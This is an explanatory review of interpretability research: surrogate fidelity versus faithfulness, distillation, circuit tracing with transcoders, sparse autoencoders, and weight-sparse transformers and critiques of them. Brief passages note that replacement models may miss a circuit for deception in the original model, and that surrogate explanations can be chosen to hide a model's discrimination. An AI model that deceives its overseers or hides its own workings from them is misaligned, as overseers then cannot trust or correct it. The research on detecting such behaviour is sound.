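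At 95% accuracy, the explaining model gets right half of the cases that the large model gets wrong, so an auditor who studies the explaining model would find only half of the large model's mistakes. The disagreements between the two models may also all fall on a single group. If 5% of a hospital's patients have a rare disease, the explaining model can differ from the large model on every one of them and still have a fidelity of 95%.

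Random queries are a slow way to find rare disagreements. If two models disagree on 1% of inputs, there is about a 5% chance that 300 random queries will find no disagreement.

Faithfulness can fail even when fidelity is perfect. The 20-unit parity network and the two-state automaton from the previous section give the same output for all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. But turning off the network's seventh unit makes it output "even" for every string with seven or more 1s. Nobody could predict this from the automaton, because no part of it corresponds to the seventh unit.

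Some papers use "faithful" for both properties. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes 8,922 simple models, one for each medical code, trained to match an existing network's predictions. The paper calls this approach "faithful by design", but the training rewards only matching outputs, which is fidelity.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

A company could use the differences between an explaining model and the original to make the original look fairer than it is. *Fairwashing* (2019) presents LaundryML, a program that searches for explaining models fairer than the large model they are supposed to explain. One of its measures of fairness is demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. LaundryML found fairer explaining models for several kinds of large model, including a neural network.

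An explaining model can hide a large model's unequal approval rates and still match most of its decisions. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are women, and the bank's model approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. An explaining model copies every decision except that it approves another 20% of the women, which raises their approval rate to 60%. It still agrees with the bank's model on 90% of all applicants, a fidelity of 90%. If women were only a tenth of applicants, the same change would affect 2% of decisions, and fidelity would be 98%.

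Many explaining models can match a large model about equally well, so whoever chooses among them can pick the one that makes the large model look best. An auditor who can query a bank's model can guard against this by calculating its approval rates directly, but an auditor who sees only the explaining model cannot.

### Students that could match their teachers but do not

A student may also fail to copy its teacher because training never finds the right weights. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by giving the student the same design as the teacher. The student could therefore have copied the teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights.

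The student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images in an experiment that used a small network for handwritten digits and plenty of extra images. Agreement was only 77% for a 20-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. Increasing training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data raised agreement on the training photographs only from 79% to 83%.

Stanton and colleagues then initialized the student with a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture or less, the trained student still matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement. Weights that made the student agree closely with the teacher therefore existed, but ordinary training did not reach them from a random start.

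*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) argued that students fail to match their teachers because they have too little capacity. Its evidence was that small students disagreed most with the largest teachers. Limited capacity can add to the problem for smaller students, but it cannot explain why a student with the same design as its teacher also fails to match it.

Two models can also agree without one copying the other. If each is right on 90% of cases in a two-class problem and their errors are independent, they agree on 82%. Stanton and colleagues checked for this with a second student trained on a different teacher. It often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the first teacher's own student did.

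Researchers could use the same control for readable students. They would train a second network on the same task, fit a tree to it, and measure how well that tree matches the first network. If it matches as well as the first network's own tree, both trees probably describe what any good model of the task would do. Someone who wants to understand the task would find that encouraging, but would learn little about the first network in particular.

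### Outside the training data

People often want an explanation so they can predict what a model will do in a new situation, but a simplified model that works well on familiar inputs may fail there. Fidelity can fall sharply even for simple students. For example, the linearity score of Eshbaugh's linear model of house prices dropped from about 0.65 to 0.29 in the lowest-income areas.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this in small transformers by simplifying one part at a time and leaving the rest unchanged. They trained the transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten levels deep. They then tested whether the models chose the right closing bracket when its partner had opened at least ten positions earlier. The first layer seems to compute each position's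 nesting depth, and the second attends to the most recent unclosed bracket.

The second layer selects which positions to read from by comparing lists of numbers computed for each position. Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists to as few as four numbers, keeping the directions in which they varied most. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost every time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often differed from it, so a researcher relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles them.

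The compressed lists seem to keep coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones. A feature can account for little of the variation in a network's activity and still be essential for handling new inputs.

Another simplification had the opposite effect. The original model spreads its attention over several positions, so Friedman and colleagues made it attend only to the highest-scoring one. This version matched the original on unfamiliar patterns too. But it did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training, which the original got right about 75% of the time, so it no longer matched the original's behavior.

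The researchers found similar gaps in larger transformers trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on other programming languages, but no less well on more deeply nested Java. The gap was greatest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. These were still small models, and simplifying several parts at once might produce larger gaps.

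Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty with living cells. Friedman and colleagues point out that some neurons in the retina respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so researchers who tested them with simple bars and grids could not have discovered this.

Some explanation methods change the model before explaining it. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) criticises one such method for explaining CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. The method merges the parallel attention heads in certain layers into one, then presents its explanation of the altered network as an explanation of the original. Cui and Fan work on competing methods, so they are not neutral, but their objection is easy to test by comparing the two networks' outputs.

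### Agreement on answers, reasons and mechanisms

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels at which one model can stand in for another. The paper examines whether an open language model, whose weights anyone can inspect, can help explain a closed one that outsiders can only query. The open models were not trained to imitate the closed ones, as a student would be, but researchers can make the same comparisons with a student.

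The main test used yes/no questions about short passages and eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For predictions, Chlenski and colleagues compared the models' log-odds:

$$\ell = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

For attributions, they measured how much a sentence in the prompt mattered by removing it and recording the change in $\ell$. For mechanisms, they compared changes in the models' internal activity and attention patterns, which was possible only for open models. The table shows $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's.

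| Level | What the researchers compared | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds of the answer | 0.72 |
| Attribution | Effect of removing a sentence | 0.45 |
| Attribution | Effect of removing a word | 0.17 |
| Mechanism | Attention to each part of the prompt | 0.90 |
| Mechanism | Size of the change in internal activity | 0.84 |
| Mechanism | How far that change points towards "yes" or "no" | 0.20 |

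The figure of 0.45 is well above the 0.175 that Chlenski and colleagues got after shuffling the attributions. But it is well below the 0.91 or more they got when they repeated the measurements, so noise cannot explain most of the disagreement.

The open models attended to much the same parts of each prompt, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how removing a sentence affected another model. A researcher who saw two models attending to the same words might therefore wrongly conclude that those words mattered equally to both.

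The gap between predictions and attributions comes partly from how $r^2$ works. Suppose two models' scores average +3 when the answer is yes and −3 when it is no, and vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. Across all questions, $r^2$ is about 0.48, even though the models agree only on the answer. An attribution compares the same model's scores with and without a sentence, so the shared difference between yes and no cancels out.

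Chlenski and colleagues checked by analysing questions whose correct answer was yes separately from those whose correct answer was no. Median agreement was 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions on the yes questions, and 0.41 and 0.43 on the no questions. On questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed much better than predictions did, at 0.56 against 0.21 for yes and 0.51 against 0.20 for no. The better-supported conclusion is that predictions and attributions each agree only partially, and that high agreement on one does not guarantee high agreement on the other.

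An open model can still be a useful guide on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answers did not indicate when its predictions about GPT-4o were reliable.

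*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Explanations from two Qwen models, including one with 14 billion parameters, reached over 90% fidelity to explanations made with GPT-4o. These percentages are not comparable with the $r^2$ values because the tasks and scoring differ. The paper also screens models before relying on their explanations, which fits the advice of Chlenski and colleagues to measure a substitute's validity before using it.

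### Testing an explanation against chance

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested many regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 regions will pass by chance.

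*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, in which methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such networks have no learned mechanism to explain.

The paper also reports a new test on BERT, an early language model. For each layer, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell from the layer's activity whether a film review was positive or negative. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, they could not statistically distinguish any trained layer from the random ones, although the later layers showed a trend in the expected direction. The classifiers' success therefore may not mean that BERT had learned to represent sentiment at every layer. In a second test, on nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, only the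 middle layers could be distinguished from the random ones.

A network with random weights still passes on a scrambled version of its input, so a word such as "awful" leaves a trace in the network's activity that a classifier can learn to detect. The classifier's success shows that the activity contains the information, but not that training put it there or that the network uses it.

The test itself is simple. The researcher chooses a score for the explanation, computes it for the real network, and repeats the whole procedure on $B$ randomised networks. If $k$ of them score at least as well as the real one, the $p$-value is

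$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

If seven of 100 randomised networks match or beat the real one, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. Even 20 randomised networks are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them does as well as the real one.

Passing this test rules out one kind of chance result, but it does not rule out other explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the more serious problem. In the earlier example, where either of two neurons can switch on an output, one analyst may credit the first neuron and another the second, and more data of the same kind will not settle the disagreement. When several explanations still fit, the paper recommends reporting them all, with their uncertainty, instead of picking one.

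### Replacing part of a language model

All the students described so far imitate a model's final outputs. Researchers can also train an explaining model to imitate a model's internal computations. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this at Anthropic for an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A layer of a transformer usually has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP then processes the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues left attention in place and replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than the original neurons. If $x^\ell$ is the activity entering layer $\ell$, the transcoder computes

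$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The first equation gives the activity of the features, where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The second adds up the contributions of features from this layer and all earlier ones to estimate the MLP's output, $y^\ell$. Training reduces the error in this estimate and penalises active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku, but only about a hundred were active at each position.

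When the team replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the resulting model's top prediction for the next word or word fragment matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was demanding because it used only cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. But errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers use a different version to explain individual prompts.

This local replacement model, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* also calls it, adds a correction to each estimate. For a prompt that produces activity $x_0$, it uses

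$$\tilde y(x) = \hat y(x) + \big(y(x_0) - \hat y(x_0)\big)$$

The bracketed term is the error on that prompt, and the researchers hold it fixed. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original model. At $x = x_0$ the estimates cancel and the formula returns $y(x_0)$, so the local model's output is identical to the original's.

This perfect match is not evidence that the transcoder works well. A transcoder that always returned zero would also match perfectly, because the error terms would supply the whole output. If the true output is 5.0 and the features account for 4.2, the error term is 0.8. If a change to the prompt then lowers the features' estimate to 3.2, the error term stays at 0.8 and the local model gives 4.0, regardless of what the original model would have given.

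The team then draws a graph of how the features affect each other and the output. In one example, the 18-layer model correctly added "DAG" after the N in an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features that favour the right letter in the right position.

The error terms show that something is missing from the graph, but nothing leads into them, so their source is unexplained. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moves between positions but not why. The word "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly through attention. They usually prune the graph to a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%, and the result often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.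 Anthropic's team says its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

The transcoder could also use different mechanisms from the original model. Suppose the original model answers a question about Paris by first retrieving France and then Europe. A transcoder feature for Paris can write "France" to the middle layers and "Europe" directly to the later ones. The graph would then show Paris leading straight to Europe, and the step through France would look irrelevant.

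The training objective can favour this shortcut. The penalty for a feature with activity $a$ is proportional to $\tanh(c\,\|w\|\,a)$, where $c$ is a constant and $\|w\|$ is the combined length of its output weights across all layers. With $c\,a = 1$, the tanh terms for two features that each have output weights of length 1 add up to 1.52. A single feature that writes to two layers, with weights of length 1 in each, has a combined length of $\sqrt2$ and a tanh term of 0.89. The single feature has the lower penalty whether or not the original model skips the middle step.

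To look for such mistakes, Ameisen and colleagues change the activity along a feature's direction and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They call this agreement mechanistic faithfulness. The results generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. Researchers outside Anthropic can run similar tests with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool that lets them set features to chosen values and observe how the output changes.

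*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that replacement models may contain features and circuits that the original lacks and miss some that it has. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the replacement, they cannot conclude that the original has none. The review suggests training replacement models to match the original's responses to interventions. It also proposes looking for a mathematical limit on how much two models' internal computations can differ when their outputs match to a given degree. Without such a limit, a low reconstruction error does not show how faithful the replacement is.

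### Which checks each use requires

Defenders of explaining models can accept these problems and reply that researchers can test an explanation rather than trust it. Researchers can check claims about the world against observations and test claims about a network by intervening on it.

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| A rule holds in the world | Compare its predictions with new outcomes or experiments |
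| The large model gives certain answers | Query it on the inputs people will use, including rare groups and unusual cases |
| The large model relies on a certain part of the input | Change that part and compare the response with the explanation's prediction |
| The large model computes the answer in a certain way | Change the relevant internal parts and see whether later activity and the output respond as predicted |

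The V4 models passed the first of these checks when images chosen with their help excited real neurons. Researchers would still need to do the experiments on real connections that Cowley and colleagues suggest before claiming that the brain uses the same circuit.

An auditor should measure fidelity separately for each important group as well as overall. If the two models agree on 90% of a group's cases, a random sample of about 36 of those cases gives an estimate with a typical error of five percentage points, and a sample of 225 reduces the error to two points. A random sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the population, so the auditor has to deliberately select more people from that group.

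Intervening on a network is much easier than experimenting on a brain, because researchers can restore the network exactly and try again. But the results can be hard to interpret. Other parts may compensate for a removed part, as in Ghosh's example of lesions, and large changes can push the network into a state that no real input would produce. Researchers therefore need to silence parts in combination, try changes of different sizes, and predict the results before seeing them.

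Showing that a large model lacks a mechanism is harder than showing that it has one. A successful intervention can provide evidence that a particular circuit affects the output. But to rule out deception, for example, researchers would also have to account for the error terms, the frozen attention and the prompts they never tried.

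## What readable networks reveal about ordinary large ones

Researchers who build readable language models mostly want to learn about the ordinary ones that people use. A mechanism found in a small or specially trained network is only a hypothesis about how a large one works, and researchers have tested some of these hypotheses more thoroughly than others.

### Induction heads and superposition

An attention head is one of several parallel units in a transformer layer that move information between positions in the text. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a story mentions "Captain Alvarez" and later "Captain" again, the head retrieves the word that followed the first "Captain" and makes "Alvarez" more likely to come next.

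Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in 2021 in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer gives each position a record of the word before it. A head in the second layer then attends to a position whose record matches the current word, and copies the word at that position. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported heads that behave this way in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. In small attention-only models, they removed the heads and showed that the model's use of earlier text depended on them. The mechanism therefore exists in large models too, but its importance there was less certain because the evidence from the largest models was mainly correlational.

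The toy model of superposition led to a looser prediction, that features in large networks lie in directions across several units. The main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder. It resembles the transcoders in the previous section, but its features $f$ reconstruct a layer's activity itself, $x$, instead of the output of the next computation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

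Training penalises active features, as it does with transcoders. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a one-layer transformer and then to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They found many features that people could name, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. These results fit superposition, but they are weak evidence that the model computes with those features, because the training objective favours sparse features whatever the model does.

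### How useful sparse autoencoders turned out to be

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recalls that the team first tried to improve scores for how well the features reconstructed a model, and that he learned little from this. The team then tried the autoencoders on tasks with measurable results. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected, but when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods worked better.

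One of these simpler methods is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activity that researchers fit to labelled examples of the concept. Another is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they add to the activity to strengthen or weaken the concept. Researchers choose the concept in advance for both methods, while an autoencoder has to find its features without that help, so it is not surprising that the simpler methods did better.

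Sparse autoencoders may not be necessary for tracing circuits either. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

A small circuit of neurons is compatible with superposition. In the toy model, the compressed state has no nonlinear step of its own, so nothing favors aligning features with single coordinates. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, which favors aligning some features with neurons during training. The hundred neurons may also serve other functions on other text, so the small circuit does not imply that each neuron has a single meaning.

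### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to keep concepts from becoming tangled across neurons, instead of separating them after training. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, because a neuron with few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others.

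Each training step updates the weights as usual, then keeps the ones furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Keeping half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, for example, gives 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough. The share of weights kept falls gradually during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models it ends at about 1 in 1,000. Gao and colleagues also allow only a quarter of the values at various points in each layer to be nonzero.

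A sparse model can be widened without adding connections. Making a model sparser while keeping its total size the same gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same instead, a larger model has both simpler circuits and better predictions.

### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do it. A node in a circuit is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one of the model's shared channels. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

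Every node gets a switch. When the switch is off, the node stays at its average value over ordinary training text, which researchers call mean ablation. The weights stay fixed while an optimiser sets the switches to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \kappa \times \text{number of nodes switched on}$$

The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct continuation. Gao and colleagues usually looked for circuits with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86%.

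When a sparse and a dense model predicted ordinary code about equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Gao and colleagues also did the reverse test, and found that switching off only the nodes in the circuit badly damaged performance on the task. By these tests, the circuits are both sufficient and necessary for the task.

### How a sparse model closes a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

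Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head carries the type of mark to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each earlier position, and copies the values from the positions that match. This head uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening mark and not the text in between, and the second neuron as its value, so it copies the type of mark. A positive value makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

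The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues hope that researchers could find a circuit like this by following connections, without starting from a task. That is less likely for their other examples. The components of the bracket circuit described below have 283 connections, and the nodes left out of its description have another 1,217. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

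### A weakness that dense models share

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over the text so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

The model therefore measures how common opening brackets are instead of counting them. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens (the words and symbols the model reads) give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. That is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list should make the model mistake that list for a nested one.

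Gao and colleagues tried both, and the model made the mistakes they expected. The long lists caused errors in the isolated circuit, the whole model, and dense models of similar ability. The errors in dense models are the study's best evidence that researchers can learn something about ordinary networks from a readable one. They don't establish that dense models also average brackets, because long lists could be difficult for other reasons. A stronger test would be to find the average inside a dense model and change it.

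Gao and colleagues found that the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models that started training from different random weights. This is another sign of similarity, but Chlenski and colleagues found that agreement on predictions does not guarantee agreement on reasons or mechanisms.

### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because modern chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save them little work. On one widely used chip, the circuits that multiply such blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the others. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and that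 nobody will be able to train a leading model this way.

They also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which announced the work, cautions that there is no guarantee the approach will extend to more capable systems.

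Deleting weights from a model after ordinary training would take much less compute, but it does not seem to simplify the model's circuits in the same way. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), removing weights from a trained image-recognition transformer made its circuits larger. With 70% of the weights gone, a typical circuit's share of the nodes rose by 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers chose which weights to remove. With 90% gone, the circuits were also slightly less faithful. The simpler circuits in Gao and colleagues' models probably depend on the network learning its task while it has few connections.

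### Four signs that the circuits are unfaithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two language tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found four signs that they misdescribe the models they came from.

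The first came from a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "when" after a sentence opening about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. A good language model wouldn't do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The real version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

The second sign was in the circuit for the real task. In the full model, an attention head attends from the end of the sentence back to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every word. This still works because the only remaining values are strong at names and close to zero elsewhere. The circuit leaves out the attention pattern that the full model relied on.

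Drori also found nodes whose meaning changes after pruning. One responds positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the pruned model. Another distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning.

The last sign is that pruned circuits can fail on new inputs that the full model handles well. In this task, a sentence such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him", because the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can get these right by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender, but only the first rule also works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Drori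 pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of those 77 gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences.

### How pruning can create a mechanism

One explanation is that pruning can remove one of two effects that cancel out in the full model. Suppose one node raises the score of "when" by 3 after a girl's name and another lowers it by 3. If pruning removes only the second node, the pruned model starts to predict "when", and the circuit appears to contain a mechanism that the full model never used.

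A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar problems with another method, suggested a stricter test. After the researcher chooses the nodes to keep, a second optimiser selects which of the other nodes to switch off to make the circuit fail. In the example, it would switch the second node back on, and the false mechanism would disappear. The commenter added that the optimiser needs limits, or it could break faithful circuits too by exploiting random noise.

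Drori found another way that pruning can artificially improve a circuit's predictions. Before making its prediction, the model rescales its activity to a standard size. Suppose the activity has a total size of 10, of which 0.5 favours the right word. Rescaling the total to 1 reduces that part to 0.05. If pruning cuts the total to 1 but keeps the 0.5, that part stays at 0.5 after rescaling, ten times as strong as before. When Drori kept the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes. Fixing the scale made the circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another, so it is not a complete solution.

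### What the dispute leaves standing

Gao and colleagues had already written that their circuits do not pass the strictest test of faithfulness, which requires a node outside the circuit to be replaceable by any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average. They argued that mean ablation should usually make a circuit look worse than it is. Drori's nonsense task suggests that an optimiser can find circuits that mean ablation makes look better than they are.

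Drori's evidence has its own limitation, because Drori found those circuits by setting unused nodes to zero instead of to their average, which is called mean ablation. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have needed about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name. Another commenter, who praised the evidence that nodes change their roles, had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. OpenAI has released its models, so researchers could repeat Drori's tests on them with mean ablation and see how much of the problem remains.

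Drori blames the pruning method and takes no position on sparse training itself. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted how the full model would behave on unfamiliar inputs, a kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed. Each of the other circuits needs its own test of this kind.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also study a sparse model without pruning it. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 ICML abstract, reports short, accurate descriptions for 17–35% of nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), a longer paper, reports matching figures and gives the method in detail.

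A program sets one weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those places and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions, each in the form of a short computer program that picks out certain positions in a text. To score a description $d$, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where $d$ applies:

$$\text{recovery}(d) = 1 - \frac{L_d - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

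Here $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_d$ the loss with the weight active only where $d$ applies. A second test keeps the weight active only where $d$ does not apply. A description is good if it recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, its opposite recovers at most 25%, and it applies to no more than half of all positions.

Suppose we describe a weight as mattering only at the words "import" and "from", and removing it everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If keeping it only at those two words gives a loss of 2.001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If keeping it everywhere else gives 2.009, that recovers only 10%, and the description passes the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a weight in OpenAI's model that matters almost exclusively at those two words.

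Each description was scored first on the text it came from, then on one new sample. To pass the strictest test, a description needed a reliably good average score over ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (code) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
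| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference figures come from a single new sample. Under the strictest test, the rates roughly halve for the sparse models and fall almost to zero for the dense ones. The longer paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same design and training text.

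Part of the gap may come from the measurement. A dense model spreads its computation over so many weights that removing one changes the loss too little to measure easily. The sparse models have more weights with large effects, and about a quarter of those passed the strictest test. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions can also shift the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stays the same.

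Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this includes the weights that are zero and need none, which make up about 99% of OpenAI's model. Of the weights that do something, 85% failed the strictest test. A description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Because the method removes one weight at a time, it can miss weights that compensate for each other, as in Ghosh's example of lesions.

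### Whether sparse and dense models share circuits

Researchers can compare the circuits of sparse and dense models directly, but the results depend on how they do it. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They then compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero.

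The two models shared few groups of connections, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. Many attention heads had equal importance scores, so the overlap between the models' top ten heads depended on how Sheng and Fu broke ties. With a fixed rule, the top heads overlapped much more than the groups of connections did, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

Suppose 50 heads tie in both models. A rule that takes the first ten by number picks the same ten in each model, which looks like perfect agreement. Choosing ten at random for each model would give lists that share only two heads on average. The perfect agreement comes from the numbering, so it isn't evidence about the models.

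Two networks with different wiring can still carry out the same steps, using different attention heads. But researchers cannot assume that a circuit found in a sparse model has a counterpart in a separately trained dense model.

### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues try to create that correspondence by training a sparse model to work like a particular dense one. This combines the two routes, because the sparse model is readable from the start and is also a student of the dense model. It has to match the dense model at every stage of the computation, not only in its outputs.

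The models are linked before every attention block and every MLP by a bridge, a pair of small translators. One, $e_i$, turns the dense model's activity $h_i^{\text{dense}}$ at stage $i$ into the form that the sparse model uses, and the other, $r_i$, translates back. Training reduces the translation errors, which apart from a scaling factor are

$$\sum_i \big\|e_i(h_i^{\text{dense}}) - h_i^{\text{sparse}}\big\|^2 + \big\|r_i(h_i^{\text{sparse}}) - h_i^{\text{dense}}\big\|^2$$

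Even if the activity is translated accurately, the sparse model could use it differently, so Gao and colleagues also run hybrids of the two models. A hybrid might start in the dense model, cross a bridge at stage 3 and finish in the sparse one, and training pushes its final predictions towards the dense model's. Other hybrids cross in the opposite direction. Two models with eight blocks each can be combined in 256 ways, so training uses only hybrids that cross once.

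Gao and colleagues tested bridges on one dense model with four layers. In the first test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have after a single quotation mark, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after "return True", where it does not belong, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

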